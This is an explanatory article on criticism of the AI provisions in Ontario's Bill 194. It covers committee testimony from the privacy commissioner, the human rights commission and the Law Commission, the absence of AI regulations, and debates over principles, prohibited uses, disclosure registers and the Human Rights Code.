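# Criticism of the AI provisions in Ontario's Bill 194

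## What does Bill 194 say about AI, and who criticised it?

Bill 194 is an Ontario law on digital security, privacy and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by public bodies. Ontario's legislature passed it in November 2024 as the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024. It has two schedules. Schedule 1 enacts a new statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 ("the Act"), which covers cyber security, AI and children's digital information. Schedule 2 amends the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), the province's public sector privacy and access law.

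The Act is Ontario's first statute on AI in the public sector. Its AI provisions drew objections from the province's privacy commissioner, its human rights commission, its law reform agency and several academics and policy groups. Most of these critics said they wanted Ontario to legislate on AI, but they objected that the government had listed the subjects of future rules while setting very few of the rules themselves.

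### Statutes, regulations and "prescribed"

An Ontario statute starts as a bill. Members of the legislature debate it, a committee may hear witnesses and propose changes, and the house votes. Royal assent then makes it law. A regulation is also binding, but cabinet (which statutes call the "Lieutenant Governor in Council") or a single minister makes it under a power granted by a statute, without a vote in the legislature. Lawyers call a statute a framework law if it consists mostly of such powers and leaves the binding detail to regulations.

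In the Act, "prescribed" means specified in a regulation, so a duty on "prescribed" bodies does not apply to any body until a regulation specifies which bodies it covers.

Section 9 of the Act, on children's data, shows how this works. It allows cabinet to control how "prescribed" school boards and children's aid societies handle digital information about people under 18. For its first seventeen months in force, it required nothing of anyone. Cabinet made the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) on 12 March 2026, and since 1 July school boards have had to notify parents or students when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software companies. The regulation applies only to school boards, as the law firm Hicks Morley pointed out in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), so the notice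 rule does not cover children's aid societies.

### The AI sections in order

Section 1 of the consolidated text, the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that draws inferences from its input and produces outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The definition is close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but leaves out the closing sentence about how systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. Cabinet can add other kinds of system to the definition by regulation.

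The same section defines "use" broadly, to cover systems that a public body built or bought, systems that a third party developed for it, and systems that are publicly available. On the face of it, the definition includes both a caseworker drafting letters in a free chatbot and a hospital running a triage tool it paid for.

The definition of "public sector entity" is also broad. It covers every institution under FIPPA except the Legislative Assembly, every institution under the equivalent municipal law, children's aid societies and school boards. This includes ministries, hospitals, universities and municipalities. The law firm Dentons called the exception for the Assembly the only notable change between the bill as introduced and the bill as passed.

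Section 5 contains most of the duties. It applies to a public sector entity only if a regulation has named that entity, and only if the entity uses or intends to use an AI system in circumstances that a regulation has also specified. An entity that meets both conditions must:

- provide information to the public about its use of the system, in accordance with the regulations;
- develop and implement an accountability framework, again in accordance with the regulations, which may dictate its form, assign roles to particular people and require documentation of each phase of use;
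- take whatever steps the regulations specify to manage risk, which may include reporting and record-keeping;
- follow any other requirements in the regulations, such as a rule confining a system to stated purposes;
- refrain from any use that the regulations prohibit.

The Act uses "shall" throughout, which makes these duties mandatory in form, but regulations must determine both who owes each one and what it requires. The Act itself bans no use of AI. If cabinet banned one under section 5, the ban would bind only bodies that a regulation had already brought under that section.

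David Arbuckle, who heads an association of Ontario municipal managers, told the legislature's justice committee that King township already uses AI in customer service, and that municipalities like it are working without a provincial framework. King is a public sector entity under section 1, and its customer service tool very probably counts as an AI system. But section 5 imposes no requirements on the township unless cabinet names municipalities, or King itself, and describes circumstances that fit. That may not happen soon. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's (2024) transcript for 15 November, Arbuckle said his discussions with the ministry suggested that municipalities were not the bill's specific target.

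Section 6 contains the Act's human oversight rule. It has its own list of prescribed entities, which need not match the list for section 5, and it applies only when an entity is using an AI system in prescribed circumstances, not when it merely intends to. The entity must disclose information about the use and ensure that an individual oversees it and provides additional information about it. The section does not define what oversight involves, such as whether the individual must review each decision or have the power to reverse one. Regulations would have to settle that. Section 6 also does not specify who receives the disclosure, whereas section 5 requires information to be provided "to the public".

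Section 7 gives cabinet the power to fill all these gaps. It follows sections 5 and 6 almost clause by clause, authorising cabinet to name the entities, describe the circumstances, set the content of each duty, prohibit uses and create exemptions from disclosure. The list follows the word "including", so cabinet's power to regulate AI in public bodies is not limited to these items. Section 8 gives the responsible minister alone a narrower power to set technical standards for entities the minister names. Both sections use the word "may", so neither cabinet nor the minister has to make any regulation, and there is no deadline.

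The government described the AI sections in much the same way. Todd McCarthy, who sponsored the bill as Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, told the committee that it would create a common definition of AI for the public sector while "setting the stage for potential future regulation" of some organisations.

### In force, without an AI regulation

Sections 5 to 8 of Schedule 1, which cover AI, have been in force since 29 January 2025. The consolidated text has that start date at its head but omits the section on commencement. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025), which the lieutenant governor approved on cabinet's advice on 28 January 2025, brought sections 1 to 16 of the schedule into force the following day.

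On the available evidence, the duties in sections 5 and 6 are in force but bind no one, because no AI regulation has been made under the Act. In March 2026 Hicks Morley noted that cabinet had just filed two regulations under the Act, neither of them on AI. The Government of Ontario's guidance page, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, lists the same two, one on cyber security and the other on school boards' handling of student data. In September 2026 an analyst's entry in the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the expected benefits as conditional on regulations being approved.

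Ministries and provincial agencies have some AI rules under the separate Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive. That directive's authority must come from outside the Act, which lets the minister issue directives on cyber security and on children's technology but not on AI.

### How the bill passed

McCarthy tabled Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. Michael Parsa MPP's *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024), a government member's copy of that day's news release, led with cyber threats to health care and education and mentioned AI in a subheading as "laying groundwork". The government posted a consultation document the same day and took comments until 11 June. Second reading debate began on 28 May, paused for the summer and ended on 22 October.

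The Standing Committee on Justice Policy heard witnesses on 14 and 15 November. It accepted written submissions until 6 p.m. on the second day, a Friday, and members had until the following Tuesday afternoon to file amendments. The bill received royal assent on 25 November, ten days after the hearings ended.

Chris Glover of the opposition New Democrats attacked the process in his first question to McCarthy on 14 November. He said the summer consultations "were private consultations" and that only the governing Conservatives had been invited (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He argued that if the house had finished second reading before the summer, the bill would have gone to committee and members of every party could have taken part.

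McCarthy had already called the government's consultation "extensive". He replied that ministry officials had spent many years talking to industry, academics and the privacy commissioner before the bill was tabled, and that the government had received many submissions since. He did not answer the point about who had been invited over the summer.

The two accounts are compatible. Anyone could respond to the posted document before 11 June, and several of the bill's critics did, while Glover was talking about the meetings that followed. McCarthy listed recent meetings with boards of trade and chambers of commerce in five cities, a round table with the Kitchener start-up organisation Communitech, and sessions with the Vector Institute, an AI research body. He named no privacy or human rights group. But Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, testified an hour later that her office had seen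 "significant consultation" in a collaborative and open process while the government was developing the bill. She objected that the government had not adopted many of her recommendations.

Open North, a Canadian non-profit that works on data and technology governance, later took up that last point in *Reflecting on the missed opportunity of Ontario's Bill 194*, which describes the process as largely "tokenistic". Open North judged the process against two established scales of public participation. On Arnstein's Ladder, which ranks processes by how much influence the public has, it put Bill 194 on the lower rungs, where officials collect opinions but don't have to act on them. Under the other scale, from the International Association for Public Participation, officials must report back on how public input affected the decision even in a basic consultation, and Open North found no sign that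 Ontario had done so. By contrast, it praised the province's 2022 consultations on a Trustworthy AI Framework as excellent work, but said the government then failed to build on it.

Open North had advised on the bill and the government had not taken its advice, so it was hardly a neutral judge. Its claim that participants were left uninformed is also slightly overstated. Kosseim, when asked whether the ministry had explained why it left out her proposed amendments, said it had in some cases and not in others. But she is an officer of the legislature whom ministries routinely consult, so her experience is a poor guide to what an academic or a small non-profit heard back.

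### The critics

Kosseim heads the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), which oversees the province's access and privacy laws independently of the government. She testified on 14 November and filed a written submission that, by one committee member's count, had 37 pages and 28 recommendations. She kept up her criticism after the vote. In *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*, Singh (2024) reported Kosseim's view that the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should worry Ontarians.

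The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) has a statutory mandate to promote compliance with the province's Human Rights Code. Its chief commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, testified the same day and called the bill "a positive start" that needed human rights protections. The commission also made its case in writing in *Bill 194* and the *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024).

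The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform agency at Osgoode Hall Law School, commented only on the AI sections. On 11 June it responded to the government's consultation with its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), and on 15 November it sent the committee a further submission with the same title (2024). Its executive director, Nye Thomas, and its counsel Susie Lindsay testified that morning. Lindsay said the commission would support the bill if the government accepted all of the commission's amendments.

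The Ontario Bar Association was the mildest of the group. In a short submission of 12 November, *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), it commended the government for acting on AI and asked to comment on the regulations, where it expected much of the detail to appear. Kosseim nonetheless counted it among those who wanted firm guardrails in the statute, along with Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa professor who had responded to the spring consultation. Open North and the privacy researcher Brenda McPhail filed a joint response to that consultation. The Dais, a public policy think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, published its analysis in June 2024 as a policy brief, *Ontario Bill 194*, by Tessono, Gibson and colleagues (2024).

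The committee heard from these critics and from a larger number of technology companies, industry associations and research institutes, most of which supported the bill. When Glover asked them, several of these supporters also agreed that the bill should include a statement of AI principles.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), a national rights organisation, has no documented position on the AI provisions of Bill 194, though it may well have shared the other critics' concerns. The index of its AI work, *Artificial Intelligence*, runs from September 2023 to April 2026 and has no entry on the bill. No CCLA witness appeared at the 15 November hearing, and nobody there mentioned the organisation. The CCLA did join other groups in criticising the AI provisions of a federal bill, C-27, as Khan (2023) reported in *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed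 AI legislation*. In 2026 it also attacked a different Ontario bill, Bill 97, over access to government records, but did not mention the Act.

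## Should the safeguards have been written into the Act itself?

Critics' main objection to the AI sections is that the legislature approved a set of powers and left cabinet to write the rules later. The duties in sections 5 and 6 bind no one without a regulation, so cabinet decides who has to comply and what they have to do, without another vote in the legislature. A later cabinet can loosen or revoke the rules in the same way. The Act also sets no deadline for making regulations, so the duties could remain without effect indefinitely.

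As a rough measure of the problem, Glover told the committee that he had found the word "transparency" once in the bill and "regulation" 52 times, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript for 14 November. McCarthy replied that Bill 194 had a regulation-making authority "like any act". It does, but most statutes settle more than this one before leaving the rest to regulations. FIPPA, for example, gives people a right to see government records in the statute itself and leaves matters such as the amount of a fee to regulations. None of the duties in sections 5 and 6 of Bill 194 is settled in the statute in this way.

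The Law Commission of Ontario complained in its November submission that the AI provisions filled only a page and a half. It wrote that without direction in the statute, there was no assurance that regulations would deal with subjects such as impact assessments, risk categories or explanations of decisions. It also objected on democratic grounds that Ontarians might get no chance to review or take part in most of the important choices. It rejected the idea that existing law already covered these issues, because its earlier reports had found many gaps in case law and legislation.

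Scassa, the University of Ottawa professor, wanted a purpose clause, a section near the start of a statute that sets out its purpose and guides how courts read the rest. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) quotes her draft, which would have committed public bodies to developing, adopting and operating AI in a way that is transparent and accountable and respects Ontarians' privacy and human rights.

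Scassa also warned that regulations under the Act could set lower standards than the province's privacy laws, producing an "unnecessarily confusing and misleading system". She was writing about the sections on children's data, but AI regulations could overlap with privacy law in the same way. Section 14 of the bill partly addressed this problem by providing that any other statute or regulation prevails if it conflicts with the Act or its regulations. A lax AI regulation could not authorise a hospital to do something that FIPPA forbids, but a manager who read only that regulation might still believe it was allowed.

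The IPC accepted that a government regulating a fast-changing technology would want to leave much of the detail to regulations. It objected to leaving out of the Act what it called "higher-order rules and principles", which reflect a society's values. It pointed to the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had also deferred its main obligations to regulations. The federal government changed its approach after heavy criticism, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In Open North's view, this left Bill 194 as Canada's only significant AI legislation.

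### Principles and prohibited uses

Kosseim asked the committee to add a set of principles and a list of prohibited uses to the Act. Under the principles, public bodies could use AI only in ways that are valid and reliable, safe, privacy-protective, transparent, accountable and human rights-affirming.

The IPC's principles are more specific than their names suggest. Under "valid and reliable", the IPC wanted a system to pass independent tests before a public body adopted it, and to keep being tested in the setting where staff use it. "Safe" extended to mental health, economic security and the environment. "Privacy-protective" required clear legal authority for the personal data in a system, including its training data. "Accountable" required a risk assessment of each system and a record of its design choices.

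The IPC's draft purpose clause included these principles as a guide to interpretation. Canadian courts can strike down a regulation that is inconsistent with the purpose of its parent statute, so the clause would have given people grounds to challenge weak regulations. The IPC also wanted the principles codified as rules that public bodies must follow, with regulations adding the details. This proposal mattered more because it could have bound public bodies from the start. However, the submission has no draft wording for these rules or for the prohibited uses, though it has draft wording for many of its other recommendations.

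When Glover asked what the prohibitions should cover, Kosseim gave four examples. The IPC had taken all of them from Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- systems that give people social scores, based on their behaviour or personality, that could lead to unfair treatment;
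- systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping images of faces indiscriminately;
- systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person's traits.

She did not think the list had to be complete. The statute would list only the uses that, in the IPC's view, Ontarians already reject almost universally, and Cabinet could add others by regulation.

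The position of such a list in the Act would have mattered as much as its contents. If the legislature had added Kosseim's four bans to section 5, the bans would have bound no one until a regulation named the bodies covered.

To address this problem, the LCO proposed rewriting the opening of section 5 to cover "all public sector entities" that use or intend to use an AI system. That would have immediately brought in King township's customer service tool, but also a great deal of trivial software. McCarthy described predictive text on a phone as basic AI, and the Act's definition is probably wide enough to include it. The LCO's answer was to require a minimum of disclosure for every system and heavier duties for riskier ones, but it left cabinet to define the risk categories by regulation. So even the most ambitious redraft relied on regulations for some of its central terms. It did require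 cabinet to set the categories, using "shall" where the Act uses "may".

The critics also disagreed more than Kosseim suggested in her testimony. She had counted the LCO among those who shared her position on statutory guardrails, but instead of proposing a list of prohibited uses, the LCO recommended that the government first consult lawyers, developers, community groups, police and others on what to ban or restrict. The LCO also argued for putting principles in the body of the Act, but its draft wording put them in the preamble. The IPC had warned that a preamble alone does not have the force of law and that courts may use one inconsistently.

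### Cabinet's powers and the minister's

Critics often said the bill left these choices to the minister. Kosseim said it gave the minister "ultimate regulation-making authority" over significant aspects of AI governance. Kristyn Wong-Tam, another New Democrat on the committee, spoke of rules that might or might not appear, "behind closed doors at the discretionary timeline of the minister".

The Act gives most of that authority to cabinet. On AI, the minister acting alone can only set technical standards. The minister's directives (binding instructions to public bodies) do not cover AI. One passage in the IPC's submission appears to list AI among the subjects of directives, but the submission's proposed amendments on directives deal only with sections 4 and 11, which contain the powers over cyber security and children's technology.

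The bill exempted directives from the rule that the government must publish its regulations, and the IPC objected that Ontarians might never see the directives. AI regulations have no such exemption, and McCarthy told the committee that the government would also publish any proposed regulations on its public registry. The phrase "behind closed doors" therefore fairly describes how cabinet deliberates, but it is wrong if it implies that cabinet could impose AI rules on a hospital without publishing them.

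The government's promise to consult is weaker than the duty to publish. The IPC asked for mandatory public consultation before any regulation is made under the Act, modelled on section 74 of Ontario's health privacy law, and for a duty to consult the commissioner on rules affecting privacy or access to information. Open North noted that the bill did not require public engagement. It could cite only a government statement that regulations would follow consultations with public sector stakeholders, Indigenous partners and AI experts. That list does not include the general public.

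The critics' mistake about who holds the power only slightly weakens their argument. Needing cabinet's agreement is a modest check on a minister, but the other ministers belong to the same government, and McCarthy said his ministry was developing the regulations. The legislature has no vote on the regulations, whether cabinet or a minister makes them.

### The case for flexibility

McCarthy argued that AI and cyber attacks change so quickly that "we have to be nimble and agile". He said regulations, made in consultation with experts and the privacy commissioner, would let the government keep up. Will Bouma, a government member, made the same point to the Vector Institute. He said the government had introduced the bill in the spring and it was now November, and asked whether Ontario should have to go through that process every time a new threat came up.

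Roxana Sultan, a Vector vice-president, agreed that the safeguards should not be written into the Act itself. She thought it prudent to keep the legislation broad and compatible with other countries' rules, and to make adjustments through regulations. She also conceded the critics' description of the bill, telling the committee that its AI provisions "largely serve as enabling structures" and that their practical effect would depend on future regulations. Vector had a stake in those regulations, though that doesn't make Sultan wrong about legislative drafting. She proposed that public money should go only to AI products that Vector had assessed, and McCarthy had told the committee that morning of a government investment of up to $27 million in the institute's research.

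Technation, a technology industry association, objected to putting prohibitions in the Act. Its policy specialist, Prateek Sureka, called the question "a tough one" but argued that the bill already allowed cabinet to ban uses by regulation, which would set clear limits while leaving room for innovation elsewhere. He said Ontario should start by setting high standards for adopting AI in the public sector and consider bans as the technology developed.

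Sureka, however, was answering a slightly different proposal from Kosseim's. Glover had asked him about bans on scraping data and on using AI to profile people for bail or social benefits. Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of technology, had mentioned bail and benefits that morning as examples of high-risk uses that need close control, but neither was on Kosseim's list. An industry group had reason to be wary of a general ban on AI in benefits administration, because it could block useful tools. It is harder to think of a useful public service that depends on subliminal manipulation or social scoring.

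Technation took a different position on principles. When asked whether the bill should contain the six that Kosseim had proposed, its chief executive, Angela Mondou, said yes, and so did Sultan. Skaidra Puodžiūnas of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, said "absolutely", arguing that companies can innovate more easily when they know which way the government is heading. The Ontario Chamber of Commerce's *Bill 194 Recommendations* also raises concerns about "ambiguous requirements", limited opportunities for public consultation and overly prescriptive standards.

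Kosseim accepted most of the flexibility argument. She told the committee that regulations had an important role in an "agile, iterative" system. But some things would not change with the technology. Aris Babikian, a government member, pressed her to give the government room to respond to a future no one could foresee. She answered that she could not imagine a day when Ontarians would not want public sector AI to be transparent, accountable, valid and safe. The statute could set those principles and the clearest prohibitions, and regulations could handle the rest.

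On principles, this answer seems to rebut the government's case fully. The need to be nimble is a reason to keep testing methods and reporting forms out of a statute, but not a requirement that a system work as intended. McCarthy's own testimony supports Kosseim, because he said that the bill already had principles embedded in it: no AI in secret, transparency, accountability, human judgment and risk assessment. If the government considered those principles settled, it would have given up little flexibility by making them binding.

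Whether to write prohibitions into the Act is a closer question. A badly worded ban in a statute stays in force until the legislature amends it, and the LCO's preference for consulting first suggests that not all the critics found the right wording obvious. Still, Kosseim was proposing to ban only a few uses, which European lawmakers had already defined, and cabinet would have kept the power to add more.

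She also argued, less convincingly, that regulations can exist only so far as they have a "legislative footing in the statute", and that they "cannot stand" without core provisions in the law. That is right as a general rule, but section 7 is open-ended enough that cabinet could probably already put all six principles into a regulation. The stronger objection is that nothing requires cabinet to do so.

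### What became of the amendments

The committee scheduled clause-by-clause review of the bill for 20 November 2024. Glover had told a witness the week before that his party would spend the next few days developing amendments. The Act left out the critics' main proposals for the AI sections. It has no binding statement of AI principles and no list of prohibited uses, and its duties still depend on regulations to name the bodies they cover. Open North concluded that the bill "was largely passed unchanged", which fits Dentons' comparison of the two versions.

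The government gave little public explanation for this. When Kosseim was asked for an example of the ministry's reasons, she said it had sometimes disagreed with her about whether a proposal fell within the scope of the bill, but she did not say which proposals. That would be a strange reason to reject AI principles, since the bill's preamble already contained a statement about how the public sector should use AI.

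Two of the LCO's less noticed recommendations would have made delay harder. One was a public review of the Act within two years of its enactment, which would have been due by November 2026. The other was a commitment that no provincial body would buy or use high-risk AI until the bill and its regulations were in place. That commitment would have given a government that wanted to use such systems a strong incentive to write the rules first, but it would also have kept potentially useful systems out of public services for as long as cabinet delayed.

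Cabinet has used its powers under the Act, but only for cyber security (O. Reg. 51/26) and student data (O. Reg. 52/26). Both regulations took effect on 1 July 2026. Cabinet appears to have made no AI regulation by December 2026, more than two years after the hearings. In April 2026, before either regulation was in force, Parsons called the law an "empty shell", which was then almost literally true of the Act's regulatory duties. Since July, the description has fitted the AI sections better than the Act as a whole.

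This timeline weakens the argument that regulations are faster than legislation. Bouma cited the bill's progress from spring to November as an example of slow legislation, and it took a little over six months from first reading to royal assent. Cabinet then took more than fifteen months to make O. Reg. 52/26. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the bill moved quickly partly because it left the difficult decisions for later, and a detailed AI statute would have taken longer to draft. But the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research body that supported a flexible law, had told the committee that "speed is essential" in giving public bodies a framework for managing AI. A short list of principles and bans in the Act could have given them the start of that framework in January 2025, when the AI sections came into force.

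## Does the Act guarantee disclosure and protection from discrimination?

The Act guarantees neither disclosure nor protection from discrimination. It requires public bodies to tell the public about their use of AI, but cabinet decides what that duty covers and who is exempt. It imposes no duty concerning discrimination and does not mention the Human Rights Code, the Ontario statute that prohibits discrimination in services, jobs and housing. The Code applies to public bodies anyway, so the argument in committee was largely about whether officials would think of it when they bought or tested an AI system.

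### "No AI in secret"

Section 7 gives cabinet two ways to narrow the disclosure duties in sections 5 and 6. It can make regulations that list information public bodies need not provide, or that excuse them from providing any information in specified circumstances. If cabinet brought hospitals under section 5, the Act would permit regulations that let them withhold a triage tool's error rates, or that exempt them from disclosure whenever a tool assists with emergency care.

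Some exemptions would be sensible, since a ministry that published the exact signals its fraud detection system looks for would help people evade it. But the Act doesn't limit the grounds for an exemption to, for example, security or trade secrets, and it doesn't require cabinet to weigh the public's interest in knowing. FIPPA, by contrast, lists the reasons a public body can refuse to release a record.

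The government had promised more than this. Its Trustworthy AI Framework, which predates the bill, lists "no AI in secret" as the first of three priorities, meaning that people should clearly understand how and when government uses AI. In its June 2024 submission, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) compared that promise with the province's record. Ontario already had a voluntary online catalogue of its algorithms and data tools. In March 2021 it listed eight, including a COVID-19 self-assessment tool, a screening tool for courthouses and several tools from the agriculture ministry. The LCO praised the catalogue that year but warned that it would work better if ministries had to use it. In June 2024 it still listed the same eight, although at least one ministry had probably adopted a new algorithm in those three years.

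### A public register

In June, the LCO proposed adding a mandatory online register to section 5. Each entry would have contained at least a summary of the system and an impact assessment, a structured review of the harm the system might do and how to reduce it. Public bodies would also have had to notify people subject to an AI decision, tell them of their right to contest it and, where appropriate, let them choose a human decision-maker.

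By November the Law Commission of Ontario had drafted a version with two levels. Public bodies would have to register every AI system before deploying it, and notify anyone about whom the system made or aided a decision. For riskier systems, they would also have to publish, in plain language:

- how the system's components work and how it supports the decision;
- the results of any reviews or audits;
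- a description of the training data, or a link to an anonymised copy if the data is public;
- the impact assessment.

The LCO drew most of this list from the federal Directive on Automated Decision-making, which requires similar documentation from federal departments for systems in the top two of its four impact levels.

The November draft had gaps too. It left out the option of a human decision-maker and still left the contents of a basic entry to regulations. But a public body could not have kept a system off the register because listing it was inconvenient, as it could with the catalogue.

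In its written submission to McCarthy, the Ontario Human Rights Commission asked the government to require public bodies to explain, on request, how a system had used someone's personal data, and to keep the data long enough for that person to apply to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario. It wanted this because people have one year to apply, and they can't easily tell whether a system discriminated against them if they don't know how it used their data. The Commission warned that a broad description of the types of information in an assessment would not be enough, because people would still not know how their own data had affected the result.

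### The harms the OHRC cited

The bill's preamble said that the public sector should use AI responsibly and transparently "while protecting privacy". It did not mention human rights, and both the OHRC and the LCO asked the government to add them. DeGuire pointed out that the legislature had already done this in its 2019 policing statute, which lists safeguarding Charter and Code rights among its principles.

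She and her colleagues supported the request with examples from abroad. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript for 14 November, DeGuire said the Dutch tax authority had wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud using an algorithmic system. She added that tens of thousands of families had reportedly fallen into poverty, that some victims had killed themselves and that more than 1,000 children had gone into care.

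The OHRC's written account is more restrained. It also cites 20,000 investigations, but says that about 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and that some people lost jobs or went bankrupt. DeGuire's larger number probably reflects later victim counts. The testimony is also less precise about causes. A count of children taken into care does not show that the benefits scandal led to each removal, and families' debts came from officials' repayment demands as well as from the system that flagged them. The discrimination is clearer, since the system singled people out for their ethnicity or dual nationality. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

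DeGuire also said that AI risk scoring in US health care had resulted in fewer resources for Black patients than for white patients with the same level of need. This partly reverses cause and effect. The OHRC's source was *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* in 2019. According to the passage quoted in the submission, Black patients were already receiving fewer resources for the same level of need, so the algorithm wrongly scored them as healthier. Hospitals using the scores then gave Black patients the same care only when they were much sicker. The corrected account is a better argument for testing, because an official who checked only whether a system used race as an input could miss the problem.

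Alfred Fung, a senior policy analyst at the OHRC, added an example from the UK's National Health Service. He said that basically no one under 45 could get a liver transplant, because the service's algorithm had determined that younger patients would live longer than older ones. He gave no source, and the submission to McCarthy does not mention the case. His account is probably overstated, since a score can move younger patients down a list without excluding all of them. His explanation is also incomplete, because a long life expectancy should help a patient if the score counts all the years a transplant adds, but not if it counts only the first few years after surgery.

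The submission's most useful example, which DeGuire left out of her opening statement, is an AI system that Ontario's Peel District School Board used to screen applicants for teaching jobs. In 2020, independent reviewers appointed by the province found that the system chose people who resembled earlier successful hires and may have screened out qualified racialised candidates.

### Does the Human Rights Code apply anyway?

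Brian Saunderson, a government member, thought the OHRC had answered its own objection when Fung told the committee that the Code has primacy over all other legislation. He asked whether Bill 194 would therefore be subject to the Code "in any event", whatever the bill said about human rights.

DeGuire replied, "That's not the way it works." She said legislators had a positive obligation to consider the Code and should not leave their constituents to assume that its protections were there. Courts, she added, would tell them that "unless something is written in the legislation, it wasn't meant to be".

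Saunderson was right about the law. The OHRC explains in its submission that the Code prevails over other provincial statutes unless they contain a clause specifically stating that they apply despite the Code. The Act has no such clause, and section 14 already makes it yield to other statutes. A hospital that unlawfully discriminates through an AI system therefore already breaches the Code, whether or not there is an AI regulation. DeGuire's warning about the courts poorly describes how they treat the Code, though it may hold for ordinary statutes. The OHRC's submission cites a 2006 disability benefits case in which the Supreme Court of Canada called for the Code's "expansive application". Later in the same session, DeGuire told Wong-Tam that all legislation and programs must comply with the Code, and that the Charter would still apply even if a statute set the Code aside.

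Glover tried to ask whether a future government could do that. Bouma objected, and the chair ruled the question outside the scope of the bill. The exception in the OHRC's submission shows that a future government could. But adding human rights to the Act would not have prevented it, because a later statute could have overridden that wording too.

DeGuire and her colleagues had a better argument about what officials do in practice. Fung said that unless the bill listed human rights as a founding principle, people testing a system like the liver algorithm probably would not consider age. The Peel case supports him. The Code already bound the school board, yet outside reviewers had to point out that the screening system might be discriminatory.

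A sentence in the preamble might not have changed that either. The OHRC's more practical request was to require public bodies to assess a system's effects on Charter and Code rights as part of managing risk under section 5. They would then have had to record the result.

The OHRC and the LCO had recently released a human rights impact assessment for AI. Fung said they developed it after finding that organisations needed help understanding their human rights obligations. It takes staff through questions about where a system might affect characteristics that the Code protects, such as age. However, public bodies do not have to use it, and the LCO had argued in June that organisations were unlikely to use voluntary assessments consistently.

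Saunderson asked whether it would help to build the tool into the regulations. DeGuire said it would, although she still wanted the principles in the statute. This was the closest the two sides came to agreeing on human rights. The tool remains optional because no AI regulation is in place.

### Policing and social assistance

The OHRC supported the government's attention to schools, children's aid societies and hospitals, but wanted the bill to name policing and social assistance as focus areas too. On social assistance, it cited Denmark as well as the Netherlands. Danish authorities used an AI system to look for welfare fraud and suspended people's benefits during investigations. Only 8% of about 50,000 investigations ended in any punishment.

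On policing, the OHRC was most concerned about systems that predict where crime will happen. It said some police services had begun using them with data from historically discriminatory policing. If officers have over-policed a neighbourhood, its crime figures will be higher, and a system trained on those figures will send more officers there.

The LCO made a stronger claim, that the Act's definition of a public sector entity left out police, courts and tribunals. It seems to have been wrong about police. The municipal privacy law on which the definition relies lists police service boards as institutions, and the Ontario Provincial Police is part of a ministry. The LCO's claim about courts is better supported, because the privacy laws do not list them as institutions. Cabinet can therefore bring police under section 5 without amending the Act, and it can do the same for the ministries and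 municipalities that deliver social assistance. Naming the two sectors, as the OHRC requested, would have put pressure on cabinet to deal with them early, but it would not have created any duties by itself.

### The directive and the joint principles

Ministries have disclosure rules, but these come from the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*. The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, issued the directive under a different statute. It took effect on 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 received royal assent. It binds ministries and provincial agencies, but not hospitals, universities, municipalities or school boards.

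Ministries must report their uses of AI each year to the ministry in charge of the directive, and work with that ministry to publish a list. Agencies must publish their own lists. Both must also disclose their use of AI when the public deals with it directly, as with a chatbot, or when it is involved in a decision about someone, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. They must give people a way to ask about that use, but this creates no new right to have a decision reviewed.

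Destination Ontario, the province's tourism marketing agency, provides a low-stakes example of AI disclosure. Under its *AI disclosure statement*, published content that AI has materially influenced carries a notice saying so and an assurance that staff have reviewed it.

The published list also gives the LCO part of the register it wanted. According to the Ontario Public Service's description of the dataset, each entry covers what a system does, when it launched, what data it uses and whether a human is involved. The dataset omits systems in agencies and the broader public sector, as well as uses that the government considers too sensitive to disclose. Ministers can also exempt a ministry or agency from all or part of the directive in exceptional circumstances. They need a written business case, but the directive does not require them to publish it.

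Unlike the Act, the directive addresses discrimination. One of its six principles calls for AI use that affirms human rights and is consistent with the Charter and the Code. The directive also requires ministries to identify, assess and control the risks of each use. But it does not specifically require a human rights impact assessment, so an official could follow the listed steps without using the OHRC's tool.

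On 21 January 2026, the two regulators, the IPC and OHRC, tried to fill some of these gaps with their *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The principles are meant for the whole public sector, including bodies the directive does not cover. Institutions should notify people when they are dealing with AI, publish an account of how each system works, and carry out privacy and human rights assessments at the start. The principles also warn against using a system uniformly for diverse groups, since treatment that looks neutral can still have discriminatory effects. In a letter to the head of the public service, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), the commissioners said that without this guidance, institutions might mistake uniform treatment for equality.

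The principles are not law, though the regulators "strongly encouraged" institutions to adopt them. The law firm DLA Piper described them as non-binding in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026). They still have some practical weight because the IPC and OHRC said they would use them to assess whether an institution's AI complies with privacy and human rights law, which is binding. The Hamilton Police Services Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites both the principles and the provincial directive.

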